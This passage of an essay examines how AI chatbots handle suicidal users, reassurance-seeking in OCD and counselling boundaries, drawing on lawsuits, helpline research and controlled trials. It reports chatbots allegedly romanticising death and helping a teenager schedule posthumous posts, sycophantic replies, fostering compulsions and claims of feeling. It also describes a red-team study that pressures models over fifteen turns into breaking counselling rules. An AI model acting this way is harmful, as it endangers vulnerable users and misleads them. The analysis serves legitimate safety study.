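| Stay until the person has reached someone | Can keep replying, but can't tell whether the user has called | A connection to the other service |
| Introduce the person to the new helper | Cannot do it | The power to call or send messages, and the user's consent |
| Ask later how it went | Can do it only if the user comes back to the same chat | Memory, and the power to write first |

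Rottenberg mainly needed help with the parts of a referral that ChatGPT could handle without extra features. She lived with her parents and had regular access to a therapist, so she didn't need it to find or phone a service. It could have asked what she feared would happen if she told the therapist. Since she already used it to edit cover letters, it could then have offered to draft two sentences for her to read aloud at her next appointment.

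Follow-up is harder because it depends on memory. If Rottenberg had promised to speak to her therapist on Tuesday, a model without memory could not have asked her about it in a new chat on Wednesday. Claude's memory leaves out health information unless the user opts in. That default protects the user's privacy, but Claude may have no record in a later chat that it urged the user to get help.

Knowing the user's location matters most in an emergency. An assistant can choose the right crisis line if it knows the user's country, but an ambulance needs an address, and the simplest way to get one is to ask. The assistant should then tell the user what the company might do with the address.

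### When a hotline number feels like dismissal

Some users object that automatic hotline messages feel dismissive. Someone who spends an hour working up the courage to disclose something painful, then gets back a number she has known for years, may conclude that the subject is unwelcome. Rottenberg used a popular prompt that ruled out referrals, which suggests that other people expected referrals and wanted to prevent them. Crisis lines also frighten people who expect them to send the police.

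If the same message appears whenever a user mentions suicide, she can also learn which words trigger it. She may then write that she is "tired" when she means that she wants to die, and the assistant will be less likely to recognise the danger.

But the messages are a small inconvenience, and some people don't know that 988 exists or that they can text it. A model can also misjudge how much danger a user is in, so there is a good case for giving the number even when the risk seems moderate. The Raines' complaint is partly that ChatGPT often gave no crisis resources. A company that removed the messages because users found them annoying would struggle to defend that decision after a death.

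The objection is strongest when the assistant gives only a phone number and stops engaging, because the person then has good reason to feel dismissed. The assistant could instead respond to what she wrote, ask whether she is safe tonight, and then give the number, explaining why it thinks she should talk to someone and what will probably happen if she rings.

A warmer reply is risky too, because the user may feel relieved enough to tell nobody else, which is close to what Reiley thinks happened to her daughter. Whiteside's approach is one way to handle this, because she would use the conversation to help the person talk to others. She thinks ChatGPT should have told Rottenberg that many people have been through the same thing and found someone they could trust, even though they had thought that completely impossible. An assistant could do this warmly and gently return to the question of whom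 the person might tell.

Companies could judge their referrals by whether users reach someone. A count of how often ChatGPT displayed a hotline number, such as the 100 referrals in OpenAI's defence, doesn't measure this. The assistant could ask returning users whether they had spoken to anyone, and the company could publish the share who said yes. Users might not answer truthfully, but this share would still be more informative than the number of referrals displayed.

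### OpenAI's figures and tests of the models

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). NPR applied the same percentage to that number and got more than 1.35 million people a week. The increase comes from ChatGPT's growth and doesn't show that its users have become more suicidal. The percentage counts only explicit signs, so it would miss people who write that they are "tired".

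In 2025, Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation, and his co-authors tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered 30 questions about suicide. Clinicians had rated each question by how much harm a direct answer might do. The chatbots regularly refused the six riskiest questions, and when they did, they generally suggested a friend, a professional or a hotline, according to Fortune (2025). They could recognise the extremes but did worse on questions in between, where many real conversations fall. According to Moen's summary in *red flags in a mental-health chatbot* (2026), the chatbots were about as likely to answer high-risk questions directly as low-risk ones.

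A Stanford study that Moen also describes found that general-purpose models responded appropriately to about 80% of prompts that suggested suicidal thoughts. Across all the clinical prompts, which also covered problems such as delusions, 16 human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time and commercial therapy chatbots about 50%. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Mental health experts told Chatterjee that general-purpose chatbots had become much safer in the year or so after Rottenberg's death.

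A test of single answers could easily have missed what went wrong in her case. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT gave a reply that many graders would probably have passed, since it was kind, recommended treatment and included the 988 crisis line. The problem became clear only over months, as she kept confiding in ChatGPT and told nobody else. A better test would simulate a user who returns for weeks, mentions that her therapist doesn't know, and asks again for something the assistant has already refused. Testers would check whether the assistant responded with more concern over time and tried to help her tell someone. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was developing evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health.

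One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after that announcement. According to his family's complaint, he had asked ChatGPT in late March whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. Focal News reports that it also helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are accurate, ChatGPT's later safeguards failed even when a child asked directly about killing himself.

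### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A company can try to bring in another person even when the user doesn't ask for one. Since September 2025, parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can receive an alert if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI began extending the idea to adults on 7 May 2026 with a feature called Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

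1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI tries to finish this review in under an hour.
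4. If the reviewers see a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice by email, text message or in the app.

The notice mentions that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It links to advice on how to have the conversation but doesn't quote the chat. The user decides in advance whether to have a contact and who it will be, and can remove the contact at any time. OpenAI's staff decide whether to send a particular alert.

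This is closer to a warm handoff than a hotline number is, because someone who knows the user learns that something is wrong and can go and see her. The contact has to start the conversation without knowing what the user wrote. That seems a reasonable compromise, since few people would name their sister as a contact if she might receive a transcript. The delay is more of a problem, because an hour may be fine for someone whose thoughts have been getting darker for weeks but is far too long if a suicide attempt is under way.

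Wilcox called the feature "kind of a small step in the right direction". She pointed out that a person can use another account without a contact, and that a friend who ignores the invitation may leave the user feeling worse. More broadly, she objected that the feature leaves the responsibility with the user. Someone hiding her distress from everyone may be the least likely to sign up. But people can choose a contact before they have anything to hide, and Rottenberg had a best friend and two parents she might have named.

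Parents get alerts only if they see a reason to link their account to their child's. Mathias Habib's father said of his son's use of ChatGPT, "We were not worried." The alerts can also reach the wrong person. If a teenager is suicidal because his father beats him, alerting the father could put the teenager in more danger.

OpenAI has published little about how well either feature works. It told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, and described the response to its parental controls only as "encouraging engagement from families". To judge the features, outsiders would need to know how many alerts OpenAI sends, how many are mistaken, and how often the contact reaches the user.

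Wilcox would prefer AI companies to work with services such as 988, so that a trained counsellor could join the conversation as soon as a user started writing about suicide. This would solve much of the referral problem, because the user would not have to call or explain everything again. The obstacle is the number of users. By KFF's count, 988 averages fewer than 100,000 calls a week. Even if only a tenth of the 1.35 million ChatGPT users were American, joining all their conversations would more than double the counsellors' work.

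A more realistic version might offer a counsellor to users who seem to be in the most danger and let them accept or decline. They would need to know beforehand that 988 can send emergency services without their consent.

### Laws that require a crisis procedure

Reiley and her husband decided not to sue OpenAI, and she campaigns for regulation instead. According to Moen, New York and California (under Senate Bill 243) already require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California lets people whom a violation has harmed sue the operator, and they can recover their actual losses or $1,000 for each violation, whichever is more.

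Utah's law on mental health chatbots gives suppliers legal advantages if they file a policy that includes, among other things, a procedure for responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm.

A company can probably satisfy the referral requirement in California and New York by displaying a hotline number, which ChatGPT did for Rottenberg. These laws are most useful against a chatbot that never mentions help, or mentions it only some of the time, as the Raines allege. A company might also argue that the laws don't cover its general-purpose assistant because it is not a "companion", though most people in the survey by Kwesi and colleagues used general-purpose products for emotional support. A law could avoid that argument by applying to any chatbot to which people disclose suicidal thoughts, whatever the company built it for.

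Legislators could also require an assistant to ask about immediate danger before it gives a crisis line number, to keep responding afterwards, and to offer a button that connects the user directly to a crisis counsellor. A regulator could check each requirement with test conversations. It would be much harder to write a law that requires a chatbot to recognise shame or to ask a woman why she hasn't told her therapist.

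## Repeated confession, frequent callers and heavy chatbot use

A chatbot may leave someone alone with a problem if it gives a hotline number and stops responding, but it can also do harm by responding every time someone brings back the same problem. Priests and crisis lines have long dealt with people who do this. Both found that unlimited listening could make some of them worse, and looked for ways to limit it without turning anyone away.

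### Scrupulosity and the confessors' remedy

A Catholic with scrupulosity, the obsessive fear of having sinned, may confess a moment of anger, feel relieved for an hour, and then wonder whether she described it fully or was sorry enough. She fears that otherwise the absolution did not work, so she confesses again. Clinicians treat severe scrupulosity as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and relieve the distress with repeated acts (compulsions), in this case confessing. OCD affects about 2% of American adults, and an estimated 57% of people with it get no treatment, according to *Analyzing the Contents of a Large, Public Online Peer Support Forum*.

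Ignatius of Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits, described his scruples in his autobiography. After a long, careful confession of his past life, he still worried that he had left things out. He confessed again and felt no better. His confessor told him to confess nothing more from the past unless it was very clear, but that did not help, because everything seemed very clear to Ignatius. He was tempted to kill himself before he resolved to stop confessing old sins.

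The remedy Catholic confessors came to use is for the penitent to keep to one regular confessor, not bring up sins she has already confessed, and accept his judgement about whether something was a sin and whether she still needs to confess it. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian who suffered from scruples himself, strongly emphasized this obedience.

The ban on repetition would achieve little without the other two parts. A penitent could take the same sin to the next parish, where a priest would hear it for the first time and absolve her in good faith. Obedience deals with the exception that trapped Ignatius. Somebody else has to decide which old sins are clear enough to confess, because a scrupulous person's own judgement on this is unreliable.

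Confessors based this remedy on experience, and there is little research on how well it works. Thompson (2026), in *A Study of the Experience and Understanding of Religious Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, interviewed six British ministers and noted that few studies examine how clergy affect people with religious OCD. A priest who has never heard of the disorder may mistake its symptoms for devotion. *From Doubt to Direction*, an article on scrupulosity in young people, warns that religious communities can reinforce compulsions without meaning to, for example through Catholic confession.

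### Why reassurance wears off

Repeated confession is a form of reassurance seeking, which means asking again and again to be told that all is well. The answer lowers the person's anxiety and, as *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains, passes some of the responsibility to whoever answered. But the relief is temporary. The person never learns that nothing terrible would have happened without asking, and when the doubt returns, asking is the one thing they know will help.

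Wanting support is different from wanting reassurance. For *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed patients about both. Someone who says "Tell me I didn't do anything wrong" wants certainty. A caller who says "I'm having a terrible evening, can you stay on the phone?" wants company, which a listener can give him every night without feeding an obsession.

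The psychological treatment for OCD with the most evidence behind it is exposure and response prevention. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes how it works. The patient deliberately faces something that sets off the obsession, then doesn't perform the compulsion. A scrupulous woman might call her angry thought to mind on purpose and go to bed without confessing it or asking anyone about it. She predicts that she won't be able to bear the anxiety. If she does bear it, she learns that her prediction was wrong. The old fear remains, but what she has learned now competes with it. If her husband reassures her after ten minutes, he ends the exercise before she can learn this.

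An exercise can show her that she can live without being certain that God has forgiven her, as other believers do, but no exercise can prove that he has. Therapists often hesitate to use the treatment for scrupulosity because they find it hard to separate belief from compulsion and don't want to offend the patient's faith, according to *From Doubt to Direction*.

The confessors' remedy and the modern treatment both stop the repetition, but they differ over obedience. A penitent who relies on her confessor's judgement hands him the responsibility, much as she would by asking for reassurance. A therapist might worry that she will repeat "Father says I'm forgiven" to herself whenever the doubt returns, and that repeating it will become a new compulsion. Even so, a single lasting answer leaves her with more uncertainty to tolerate than a new answer every day would.

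### One question asked ten times

Suppose a woman nursed her dying mother and once, exhausted, wished it were over. She has confessed this and received absolution. Over the next month she asks ten times, "Was I sorry enough to be forgiven?" In one version she asks her regular confessor. In the other she asks a chatbot with its memory feature off and opens a new chat each time. Their answers might go like this:

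| Time she asks | Her regular confessor | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Tells her yes, and explains that she doesn't need a perfect feeling of sorrow | Explains the Church's teaching on sorrow and tells her she has good reason to feel at peace |
| 2nd | Reminds her that he has answered this, and repeats the answer in a sentence | Gives a similar explanation, as full and kind as the first |
| 3rd | Tells her he thinks this is scrupulosity, and asks her not to raise it again | Explains again, adding that sorrow includes a firm intention to change |
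| 4th to 9th | Declines to answer, asks how she is sleeping, and suggests a therapist | Answers every time, and now also answers her doubts about her intention to change |
| 10th | Declines in a few words | Answers as if she had never asked before |

The priest and the chatbot answer her equally well the first time, but only the priest knows when she is asking for the third time. A theologian or safety tester could approve each of the chatbot's ten answers, and would see the harm only by reading them in order. The repeated answers also give her more to worry about, because she can compare ten slightly different explanations and will probably find a condition she isn't sure she met.

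Keeping to one confessor, the first part of the confessors' remedy, therefore serves largely to give the penitent a listener who remembers. Someone who visits a different priest each week is in much the same position as someone who opens a new chat. A priest behind a screen may not recognise the penitent's voice, but he can ask whether she has confessed this before. A chatbot without memory can ask the same question, and having it do so would be an easy improvement.

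Besides remembering her, the priest must be willing to disappoint her. If she asked all ten questions in one long chat, the chatbot would have the first nine in the text it was working from, but it might still answer the tenth. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) found both responses in people's accounts. One person wrote that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions altogether, and another that a chatbot had encouraged compulsions.

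Barkhuff, a Georgia Institute of Technology researcher who has experience of OCD, read 100 posts that mentioned AI on a Reddit forum about the disorder. In 31 of them, people described using AI for compulsions, mainly seeking reassurance, confessing and making decisions. They often used the clinical terms, so they knew what they were doing, and some asked other members how to stop. She selected posts about AI and coded them by herself, so her figures don't show how common the problem is among people with OCD.

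Several posters used a chatbot to avoid bothering family or friends. One suspected that friends saw an improvement only because the questions were now going to ChatGPT. Relatives who answer such questions usually get tired, and their impatience can be the first sign that something is wrong. Zaboski and colleagues argue that patients need some of this resistance in order to learn, and that chatbots remove it by answering instantly, confidently and as often as the patient likes. This inference is reasonable given what happens when relatives answer, but Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens the effect of treatment.

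Another of Barkhuff's posters had been confessing to ChatGPT and found that it helped, then realised that the conversations weren't private. The person had already deleted the email address linked to the account and could see no way to log in and erase the conversations. Someone with OCD can start to obsess over the stored record of a confession.

### The 3% of callers who made 60% of the calls

Crisis lines found the same problem in their call records. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) summarises a 2015 study by Matthew Spittal and colleagues of calls to Lifeline, Australia's largest telephone helpline. The data covered 411,725 calls from 98,174 people between December 2011 and May 2013. Frequent callers were defined as those who averaged about two calls every three days over any period longer than a week. Only 2,594 people, about 3% of the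 total, were frequent callers, but they made 60% of the calls. They averaged 95 calls each, compared with fewer than two for everyone else.

The researchers treated each telephone number as one person, so a shared telephone could make several people look like one frequent caller. They also had to leave out blocked numbers. These errors probably don't explain the general pattern, which also appears elsewhere. *Experiences, perceptions and utilization of CareLine* reports that 64 frequent callers made 68.5% of incoming calls to another telephone service. They were fewer than 1% of its users, and most were over 70.

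Pirkis and colleagues found that frequent callers to Lifeline had serious needs. In a survey at two Lifeline centres, 69 callers reported having rung at least 20 times in the past month. The most common reason, given by 86% of them, was that they regularly rang to tell Lifeline how they were feeling, while 59% said they had nobody else to talk to and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. In longer interviews with 19 of them, the researchers distinguished people who called out of habit and couldn't resist the urge, people who wanted emotional support with constant pressures, and people who called when something upset them. Most of the 19 lived alone and were unable to work.

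A helpline has two reasons to limit frequent calls: they can stop other people from getting through, and the service may be keeping the habit going. Lifeline answered 83% of its crisis calls in 2014 and believed it could answer more if frequent callers rang less. Pirkis and colleagues concluded that anonymity and unlimited access reinforced frequent calling, since a caller who reaches a new volunteer each night gets a sympathetic hearing and never has to account for what happened after the last call.

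Helplines have tried restricting the number and length of calls, and assigning each frequent caller to one worker. In a few small studies, most decades old, these measures seemed to reduce calls and, less clearly, suicidal feelings. Individual care plans had not been tested when Pirkis and colleagues reviewed the evidence. They proposed combining the approaches. A frequent caller who agreed would give up anonymity and get a specially trained worker, a plan with goals, and appointments that might go from daily to weekly to monthly. In an acute crisis, the caller could still ring the ordinary line.

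This plan looks much like the confessors' remedy, with one listener, agreed limits and someone in charge of exceptions. Pirkis and colleagues wanted a randomised trial before anyone adopted it widely, because callers might become attached to their own worker and use the ordinary line as well.

### Loneliness and dependence in four trials

The evidence on chatbots is now better than it ever was for helplines, but people often confuse experimental results with correlations in public debate. A trial can show the effects only of what the researchers assigned at random.

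*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The differences between these groups were small. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than people with a free choice, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

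In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw other people less, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start. But people chose how long to chat, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and chatted more, whatever ChatGPT did. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for a month made people lonelier.

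Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's warmth. They trained a "steering vector" *v*, a list of numbers that pushes a model towards friendly, relationship-seeking behaviour when added to its internal state *h*. They replaced *h* with *h* + λ*v*, where setting λ to 1 made the model very warm, −1 made it cold and formal, and 0 left it unchanged. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for four weeks of short weekday conversations.

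The warmer models were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at first, but only 4 points more engaging at the twentieth session. People still felt sadder about parting from them, by an average of 6 points, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. These effects peaked at a moderate setting of 0.5, and very warm models put people off. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 behaved like one set at about 0.3. Letting the model see a person's earlier chats made little difference to most of these results.

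Because Kirk and colleagues assigned the settings at random, they can say that warmth caused the attachment. It is less certain that the attachment amounts to dependence. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because those participants grew sadder about parting over the month while liking the chatbot less. One more person showed this pattern for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one. But the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew the conversations were about to end, so it may have been the sadness many people feel when something ends.

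Talking with a warm model for a month had no measurable effect on people's mental health or social lives. Those who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but they were no worse off than a separate group who had a single conversation and returned a month later. That would suggest they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is only a correlation.

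In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared a neutral chatbot with a sycophantic one that supported whatever the user thought (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). People who discussed their personal problems with the sycophantic chatbot became a little less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, though they spent as much time with other people as before. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though the researchers wiped its record of the conversation after every session.

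In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the sites in their browsers. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Their mood and general well-being did not change. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again.

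This is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary use of assistants makes people somewhat lonelier. It is weaker evidence about confiding in them, because most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked colleagues for ideas or relatives for recipes. Participants also knew which group they were in, and more people dropped out of the one-day group. Giving up AI helped people with older accounts more, but helped light and heavy daily users about equally, which counts against the idea that harm simply increases with time spent.

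None of these trials can provide much evidence about people like Lifeline's frequent callers. If 3% of users relied on a chatbot that heavily, a trial of 981 people would include about 29 of them, and the average result would hardly change even if they came to serious harm. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged under 28 minutes a day. These trials don't cover people who spend whole nights confessing to a chatbot.

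### Break reminders and return visits

OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people in October 2025 by Platformer's calculation. In response, the company has made ChatGPT interrupt long sessions with the question "is this a good time for a break?" (Windows Central, *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*). In July 2026 it also announced break reminders for teenagers and stronger parental controls (Priyadarshini, 2026, *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*).

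The other change is in training. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists emotional reliance on AI as a safety concern alongside suicide and psychosis. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that, in the company's automated tests, the share of replies that handled emotional reliance as OpenAI wanted rose from 50% to 97% with an update to GPT-5. To learn whether users became less reliant, OpenAI would have to follow them over time.

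Neither measure would do much for the woman who asked her question ten times. She never has a long session, so she won't see a reminder, and each reply is kind, accurate and free of any pretence of friendship. Her problem is only visible across chats. OpenAI carries some safety information from one conversation to the next, but for now it limits this to self-harm and harm to others. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of 114 conversations with AI companions, supports looking at the longer pattern. Signs of over-reliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, and the researchers advise companies to respond to recurring combinations of signs, because a single one means little.

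A company also has a financial reason not to examine this kind of use too closely. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't judge success by time spent, and cares more about whether people did what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". These measures are fair for most people. But the woman with the question gets what she came for in two minutes and returns the next day, so she counts as a success by both.

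Lifeline had the opposite incentive, since every extra call cost it money and kept another caller waiting. Heavy use costs an AI company money too, and a subscriber who pays a fixed fee brings in no more by chatting all night, but the company loses her fee if she decides she no longer needs the product. Therapists who charge by the session also have a financial reason to keep clients, and their profession has rules about ending treatment properly. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the safety researchers who thought of break reminders were unsure how hard to press the product team for them.

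Users' preferences add to the pressure. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where a warm model has its greatest advantage. A company that follows those reactions will build a model people like on the first day, and can make them dependent on it without intending to.

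Users could set some limits themselves. A person in treatment for OCD might tell her assistant to stop answering one particular question and to remind her of what she agreed with her therapist. She could easily evade this limit by opening a temporary chat, just as a penitent can find another priest, but that would add a moment's delay and she would know she was evading it. Sophie Rottenberg used a similar instruction to keep ChatGPT from referring her to professionals, so an assistant should accept instructions that limit reassurance more readily than ones that cut off help.

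### People who have nobody else to ask

Any limit on how much a chatbot will listen will fall hardest on people who have no one else to talk to. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 Americans who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. Of these, 32% had no professional or friend they could reach at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. Fear of being judged was another common reason for turning to a chatbot. 79% were satisfied with the conversation, but the researchers recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and people whom a chatbot had badly failed may have been less likely to respond. Still, telling someone who panics at three in the morning that human company would be better doesn't help if their therapist starts work at nine.

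A chatbot may also relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, people who texted a chatbot every day gained less than people who texted a fellow participant, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. For someone who would otherwise have no one to talk to, whether the chatbot helps at all matters more than how it compares with a stranger.

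One of the helplines' two reasons for limits does not apply to chatbots, which can talk to one person all night without keeping anyone else waiting. A company therefore has no need to ration conversation as Lifeline did. The other reason, that answering can keep a compulsion going, still applies, including to lonely people. Most of the frequent callers whom Pirkis and colleagues interviewed lived alone, and some felt unable to stop calling.

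Limiting hours of use would therefore be crude, because it would cut off the man in a panic as well as the woman with the question. An assistant could instead limit how often it answers the same question. When she asks for the fourth time, it could tell her that it has already answered and that another answer probably wouldn't help for long, then offer to talk about her mother or keep her company until the anxiety fades. Zaboski and colleagues similarly say that a person who never answers is no better for a patient than one who always does.

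Repetition can also have an ordinary cause. A woman who asks every night whether her husband's threats are serious may be in danger, and a man who keeps asking about his tablets may have a failing memory. The assistant should find out why someone is repeating a question before it declines to answer. It should respond fully whenever a person mentions suicide, however many times they have mentioned it before.

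## Therapists' boundaries and an audit of chatbots acting as counsellors

Helplines limit frequent calls partly for the callers' own good, and therapists observe more limits for the same reason. A therapist learns a great deal about a patient and reveals little about herself, which gives her power over someone who may be unhappy, lonely or in love with her. Boundaries protect the patient from that power and from the therapist's needs. They also prevent confusion about roles. If a therapist is also the patient's employer or friend, neither of them can be sure in which role she is giving advice.

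### Crossings, violations and the professional codes

*The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (Gutheil and Gabbard, 1993) defines a boundary crossing as any step outside the therapist's usual role, and a boundary violation as a crossing that harms the patient.

Gutheil and Gabbard describe a patient who had struggled for years with infertility, adopted a child, and then unexpectedly gave birth. Her therapist sent flowers to the hospital, which they considered an appropriate crossing. Another therapist offered a crying patient a tissue from a hand-tooled leather case and impulsively told her to keep the case. The therapist later realised that she had sensed the patient was about to get angry and had been trying to placate her. That gift was a violation because it served the therapist and left the patient with an obligation that neither of them had mentioned.

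Sexual misconduct by therapists usually begins with small steps, such as using first names, chatting about personal matters, or holding a session over lunch. But most such steps don't lead to misconduct, and Gutheil and Gabbard complained that juries and licensing boards treated them as proof of an affair. Kroll (2001) argued that the profession had applied the idea of boundaries too broadly. An auditor of a chatbot can make the same mistake by counting every departure from a therapist's manner as harm.

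The American Psychological Association's ethics code makes some of these limits enforceable. Psychologists must work within their competence or refer the patient to someone qualified, and must not exploit people over whom they have authority. They must also avoid a dual relationship, such as treating a business partner, if it could cloud their judgement or harm the patient. Before therapy ends, they should normally prepare the patient and suggest other help if needed. The American Counseling Association's code forbids counsellors from abandoning clients.

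How much therapists disclose about themselves is largely a matter of judgement. Gutheil and Gabbard accept a neutral example from the therapist's own life, but think that hearing about the therapist's dreams, finances or love life would burden the patient. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* says that a therapist must refuse a boundary violation even if the patient asks for it, because only the therapist is bound by a professional code.

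### What practitioners found in prompted chatbots

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues applied such codes to chatbots in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025). They spent 18 months with seven peer counsellors from an online support service who were trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors prompted GPT, Llama and Claude models to act as CBT counsellors, played the client in 110 sessions, and discussed the results in weekly meetings.

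Three licensed psychologists then judged 27 simulated sessions. To create these, the researchers took published transcripts of real sessions with human peer counsellors and had a model write its own replies to the clients' messages. From the psychologists' judgements and the counsellors' observations, the researchers drew up a list of 15 ethical violations in five groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
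| Lack of contextual adaptation | A client from the Global South was sad about breaking family rules and hurting their mother. The chatbot replied that the client's worth did not depend on other people. |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | A client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot sympathised with her pain and did not question the belief. |
| Deceptive empathy | The chatbot told a bereaved client, "Oh, dear friend. I see you." |
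| Unfair discrimination | A counsellor's messages about a female perpetrator often triggered a warning, while messages about a male one did not. |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | A client wrote of being lonely and depressed. The chatbot replied that it could not help and suggested talking to a professional or someone trusted, without giving a crisis line number. |

The reply about the father is a clear failure, because a CBT therapist would have helped the client test her belief. Other items on the list are more debatable. The practitioners counted any reference a model made to its own feelings or self as deceptive, so even a routine "I understand" was a violation. One of the 15 violations describes users more than chatbots, because people who know about therapy can correct a bad answer that others may follow.

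The study shows which failures can occur, but not how often they occur or how often human counsellors fail in the same ways. The clients in the simulated sessions had been talking to a human, so the psychologists could not see how anyone would have responded to the chatbot. All three psychologists lived in the same country. The testing ended in October 2024, and the models included GPT-3 and Claude 3, so the study is more useful as a list of things to check than as a description of current assistants.

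### Pressure over fifteen turns

*When Support Crosses the Line* (2026), a newer study by Wang, Jin and colleagues, measured how often chatbots violated 106 principles drawn from Chinese laws and professional codes. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 1,058 scenarios in which a user's request makes one of the principles harder to follow. An AI model played the user for up to 15 turns. It could claim that the matter was urgent, say that it trusted only the chatbot, or start with a small request and gradually ask for more. Before each message, the software tried out several approaches and favoured those most likely to produce a violation. An AI judge assessed every reply.

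GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models, broke a rule in 7.5% of first replies and in 31% of whole conversations. GPT-4.1 broke one in 13% of first replies and 52% of conversations. ChatCounselor, a model designed for mental health support, did worst, breaking a rule in 94% of conversations.

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the software was searching for failures. When it chose its approaches at random, the rate for one model fell from 56% to 31%. The AI judge was also imperfect, agreeing with human experts on 87% of the conversations they checked.

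Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that a model becomes more likely to break rules as a user persists. A steady 2% chance of breaking a rule in each later reply would be enough to produce GPT-5.5's result, and 2% is lower than its rate for first replies. The cumulative risk still matters to someone who confides in a chatbot every night, because a small risk in each reply adds up over hundreds of replies.

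The five most common sequences of pressure before a violation all included small requests that gradually grew. Sexual misconduct in therapy develops in a similar way, although with a chatbot the user makes the requests. A therapist would have to refuse them however gradually they grew, and a company can reasonably expect the same of a chatbot it offers for counselling.

### Money, time, roles and claims of feeling

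Gutheil and Gabbard treat the fee as a boundary because it reminds both people that therapy is work. A therapist would violate that boundary by making money on the stock market from something a patient told him. A model has no sexual or financial interest in the user, so it will not seduce a user or invent a reason for more sessions to earn money. But the company may profit from the same conversation through a subscription, advertisements and training data, and the user can't easily find out what a chat is worth to the company the way a patient can read a therapist's bill. A company could also sell romantic role-play through the same product that users talk to about their grief, and a user might confuse the two.

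Therapy sessions also begin and end at set times, and some patients find it easier to talk about painful things when they know they will soon be able to stop. Some therapists consider telephone calls between sessions necessary for certain patients, while others consider them harmful. An assistant is always available, which helps someone who panics at night but can encourage dependence.

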